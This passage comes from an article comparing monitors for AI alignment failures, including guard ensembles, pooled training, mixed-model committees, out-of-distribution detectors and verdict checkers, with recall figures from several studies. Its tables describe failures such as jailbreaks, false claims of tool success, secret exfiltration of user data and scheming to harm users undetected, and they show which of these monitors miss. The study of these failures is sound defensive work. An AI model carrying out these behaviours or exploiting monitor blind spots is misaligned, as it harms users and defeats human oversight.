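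A fair comparison between one guard and six therefore holds the total false-positive rate constant. The developer could raise the thresholds until each guard wrongly flags only a sixth of 1% of harmless messages. The total then can't exceed 1%, but each guard misses more attacks.

### Five guards that behave like one

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how well guards detect kinds of failure that are missing from their training data. Existing guards are unsuitable because they were trained on huge safety datasets, so the team built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that includes a restricted training set.

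The prompts in that set come from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that many guard datasets reuse. A language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and the team used another model's harm scores to sort the 85,164 conversations into safe and unsafe. The team then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out. They set each threshold so that 1% of safe conversations like those in the training set scored above it.

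The table shows recall for one guard based on Google's Gemma 2 9B and for a group of five such guards trained on the same data.

| Unseen failure (number of conversations) | What the assistant does | One guard | Five guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (583) | Answers a harmful request hidden in a code or a story | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| False claims about tools (1,458) | Says it has created a playlist when the tool returned an error | 0.6% | 0.3% |
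| Hidden tool use (1,488) | Secretly emails out the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Insecure code (1,998) | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scheming (1,006) | Plans in its private reasoning to harm the user without detection | 37.1% | 28.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy (2,203) | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| Controlling (1,499) | Steers the user into harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 80.4% |

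The team gave each conversation the highest of the five guards' scores and set one threshold on that score so that the group also had a 1% false-positive rate. The group's average recall was 37.1%, slightly below the single guard's 38.8%. Feng and colleagues found that the five guards' outputs were highly correlated, so the group behaved much like a single guard. With guards based on Qwen2.5-7B, the group did slightly better than one guard (33.5% against 32.0%), so the extra guards seem to have made little difference.

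These averages overstate how well the guards catch unseen failures, because they include a test set of 784 unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. Both the single Gemma guard and the group caught about 90% of those. On the seven unseen failures alone, average recall was 31.3% for the single guard and 29.5% for the group.

The guards may have high recall on controlling conversations because their training data contains similar ones. A language model used to audit a sample of that data classified 7.8% of the conversations as fitting the description of this failure, compared with less than 3% for each of the other failures. Feng's team attributes most of these matches to the auditing model's mistakes, but controlling replies may also resemble the harmful replies in the training set.

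### One new dataset per guard, or all of them together

The team then added test sets to the training data, to find out whether more varied data helps with failures that remain unseen. For each kind of failure, they compared two approaches:

- **Separate guards.** Each of six guards trains on the original data plus one of the other six test sets. A conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it.
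- **A pooled guard.** One guard trains on the original data plus all six of the other test sets.

The table gives recall for the guards based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure tested | Original guard | Best separate guard | Any of six separate guards | One pooled guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
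| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 59.9% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

Pooling clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use. At least 23% of the scheming conversations got past all six separate guards but not past the pooled guard, so adding several kinds of failure to the training data together taught it to catch scheming that adding any one kind did not. On the other five kinds of failure, the two approaches were closer, and the separate guards did better on jailbreaks.

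The comparison gives the separate guards an advantage because each has its own 1% threshold. Together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the pooled guard flags 1%. Allowing the original guard to flag 2% instead of 1% was enough to raise its average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%.

Feng's team repeated the experiment with six base models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The pooled guard did better on scheming with all six, with an average recall of 76% against 59% for the separate guards. It did better on hidden tool use with only four, and with Qwen2.5-32B its recall was 0.5%, compared with 3.9% for the separate guards. On controlling conversations, the separate guards did better with all six (87% against 79%).

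Across all 42 combinations of base model and failure, the pooled guard did better in 19 and the separate guards in 22, with one tie. Average recall was 42.2% for pooled guards and 41.3% for separate ones. Since the pooled guard raises fewer false alarms and takes about a sixth as much compute to run, it looks like the better default. Feng and colleagues are more cautious about diversity itself, concluding that it helps with some unseen failures but isn't reliable enough to depend on.

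The experiment also shows that guards given different extra data can still miss mostly the same examples. If the six Gemma 2 9B guards' misses on scheming had been independent, at least one guard would have flagged about 96% of those conversations. The actual figure was 58.4%, less than a percentage point above the best guard alone. On hidden tool use, the figure would have been about 41% if misses were independent, but it was 23.5%. These comparisons measure how much the guards' misses overlap, which average recall does not.

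Guards trained on entirely different data might overlap less. All six guards shared a base model and the original 85,164 conversations, and the largest added set was only 2.6% the size of that shared set. The experiment also has no baseline of six guards trained without the additions and combined under the same any-flag rule, so we can't tell whether the additions reduced the overlap.

The added sets differ in the kind of failure they contain as well as in who or what produced them. Adding human-written fraud to machine-written fraud diversifies the source, while adding examples of scheming to examples of ordinary harm diversifies the kind of failure. The sets' origins also overlap, since the prompts for scheming, sycophancy and controlling all come from HH-RLHF, like those in the main training set.

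Some of the improvement may also come from superficial features. The added sets contain only failures, so a guard trained on one set of tool-use failures may learn to treat tool calls themselves as suspicious. It would then catch more of the other tool-use failures, as happened here. It might also flag harmless tool use, but the false-positive test probably wouldn't reveal this because it uses ordinary chat conversations.

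### Pooling and merging in practice

In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025), O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues at DynamoAI trained one small classifier for each policy and another on many policies together. The pooled classifier had a higher average F1 than the single-policy classifiers.

However, the pooled classifier first trained on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, and the single-policy classifiers didn't. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. It also doesn't test the effect of varying the data's source, because Llama-3-70B generated all the synthetic examples.

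The best results came from a third option, merging. A merged guard is a single model whose parameters are a weighted combination of the parameters of several trained guards. O'Neill and colleagues searched for the combination with the highest F1 on a validation set. Merging lets a developer train specialised guards without running them all on each message. But the merged guard may miss unusual cases that only one of the original guards caught, even if its F1 is higher.

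A guard trained on a small dataset can also do well on average. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, a guard trained repeatedly on the same 500 examples, each with a written explanation, came within 3% of one trained on the full dataset. This is useful for a developer with little data, but it isn't strong evidence against diversity, because a guard can do well on average and still have blind spots. In MOOD, the original guard caught 90.8% of the familiar unsafe conversations but none of the insecure code.

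### Three different models against three copies

Separate guards might be more useful if they differ in more than their training data. *Poly-Guard* tested guards on examples based on the EU's AI Act, and two of them, LLM Guard and Llama Guard 2, seem to have complementary strengths. In one category of violation, LLM Guard had an F1 of 0.654 and Llama Guard 2 had 0.106. In another, Llama Guard 2 led by 0.689 to 0.247. But LLM Guard scored close to 0.667 in many categories, which is the F1 a guard would get by flagging everything if half the examples were harmful. Some of its high scores may therefore come from flagging indiscriminately.

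In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of mixed committees, using all 20 possible groups of three from six small language models of different families. Each model judged whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, and a group flagged the reply if at least two members judged it harmful. They compared these groups with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B that used the same instructions and voting rule.

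The committees judged replies from five chatbots to 5,000 prompts. The table gives the median for the 20 mixed groups and the result for the three copies.

| Chatbot | Recall, mixed groups | Recall, three copies | False-positive rate, mixed groups | False-positive rate, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
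| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the mixed groups had fewer false alarms and higher precision (the share of flags that are correct) on the two GLM chatbots, and suggest that flagging fewer replies doesn't fully explain this. But the mixed groups also caught fewer harmful replies from those chatbots, and on the Qwen chatbots the pattern reversed. In every row, the committee with higher recall also had more false alarms, so the figures don't show that mixing models improves recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

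There are other reasons for caution. Only one of the six models served as the three-copy baseline, so traits specific to that model could explain some of the differences. A larger Qwen model produced the labels used as the correct answers, and 10 of the 20 mixed groups included a smaller Qwen model that might make the same mistakes. Another model checked the labels on 100 replies and agreed with 99, but only nine of those replies were harmful according to either model.

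In one case, a mixed group flagged a story that all three Llama copies passed. phi-4 wrote the story, in which girls humiliate a sexist boy, and the labelling model classified it as harmful. The mixed group flagged it because its Qwen and Gemma members outvoted its Llama member. Chen's team doesn't report how often errors coincided, so this case may be unusual.

The number of flags is useful whether or not mixed groups are more accurate. Replies flagged by more members were more likely to be harmful, so a company could block those with three flags and have people review those with one or two. Reviewers would then catch some harmful replies that only one member flagged, which a majority vote would let through. The members can also run at the same time, so the company waits only for the slowest one, although it pays for all three.

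None of this tests varied training data for guards, because the judges are general-purpose models that differ in size, architecture and training.

### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to pair a guard with a model that does a different job. An out-of-distribution detector measures how unlike the training data a conversation is, without judging whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues combined their guard with two such detectors:

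- **Perplexity** measures how hard the text is to predict. The team trained a language model on safe conversations and then averaged its difficulty in predicting each token of a new one.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the guard's internal activations for a new conversation lie from its activations for safe training conversations, after accounting for how much those normally vary.

The team added the detector's score to the guard's, giving it as much weight as possible without lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They chose this weight without using any of the unseen failures. Adding both detectors raised Gemma 2 9B's average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter one alone (36.7% against 36.0%).

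Recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming, but it stayed below 3% on both tool-use failures and insecure code. Perplexity works poorly on tool-use failures because only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Sycophantic replies are easier to detect because flattering language runs through the whole text.

The guard with both detectors had higher recall than the pooled guard from the diversity experiment on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling, but lower recall on the other four failures. Averaged over all seven, recall was 51.8% for the pooled guard and 39.2% for the guard with detectors. But the pooled guard learned from six other kinds of failure, some closely related to the one being tested, while the detectors needed no new examples. A developer could combine the two approaches, though Feng's team didn't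 test this.

Detectors can cause far more false alarms on unfamiliar messages. When the team machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, while the guard with both detectors flagged 97.8%. The 1% false-positive rate had applied only to familiar conversations.

The Mahalanobis detector caused most of this problem. Paired with only the guard, it flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili examples to its training data reduced this to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. The fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but 7.6% is still a high rate for Swahili speakers. Feng and colleagues didn't test other harmless but unfamiliar material, such as other languages or specialist subjects, which might need examples of its own.

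A gentler variant had a language model rate how certain it was about whether a conversation followed a set of safety principles. Adding this rating to the Gemma 2 9B guard's score raised average recall to 41.2%, and the combined score flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. With the other five base models, the change in average recall ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of about 3.

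A detector trained on safe conversations probably wouldn't catch the request about the elderly neighbour, because the request's ordinary, affectionate messages would resemble its training data. Detectors are more promising for attacks in strange formats than for harmful requests in everyday language.

### Predicting when a guard is wrong

A company could also train a model to predict, from a message and a guard's verdict on it, whether the verdict is correct. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose this in *CorrectGuard* for services where privacy rules prevent people from reading users' messages.

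The team tested this with three guards on 13 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. They held out one dataset at a time and gave the checking model examples from the other twelve. This is harder than testing on familiar data, but some of the datasets are related. For example, two appear to be versions of the same prompt-injection collection, so the checking model could still be given examples from one when the other was held out.

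The strongest checking model was GPT-5.4 with ten examples in its prompt. The table lists each guard's average accuracy and how often the best version of this checker correctly judged that guard's verdicts. It also shows the best checker the team fine-tuned from Phi-4, a smaller model.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4 checker | Phi-4 checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion parameters) | 58% | 84% | 73% |
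| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 69% | 83% | 76% |

A checking model is in effect a second guard that also receives the first guard's verdict, because marking a "safe" verdict as wrong amounts to judging the message unsafe. GPT-5.4 may do well here simply because it is better at judging attacks. Faulkner and colleagues compare its checking only with trusting every verdict, so the study doesn't show whether having GPT-5.4 classify the message directly would work just as well.

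Smaller checkers were less reliable. Using one fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B gave worse results than trusting every verdict of Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Even GPT-5.4 improved on Qwen3Guard's accuracy in only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the prompt. Faulkner's team also reports that checkers shared some failures, so a second checker wouldn't necessarily catch what the first missed.

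The checkers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy on unfamiliar data. Even for the best-calibrated fine-tuned checker, the two differed by about 20 percentage points on average, so a company couldn't use the confidence scores to estimate how often its guard is wrong.

The scores were more useful for deciding which verdicts to review. If a company ranked verdicts by the checker's score, it could accept 24% to 36% of them, depending on the guard, with an error rate of at most 10%. The rest would need a stronger model or a human reviewer. If most messages go to the stronger model, running it on all of them may cost little more.
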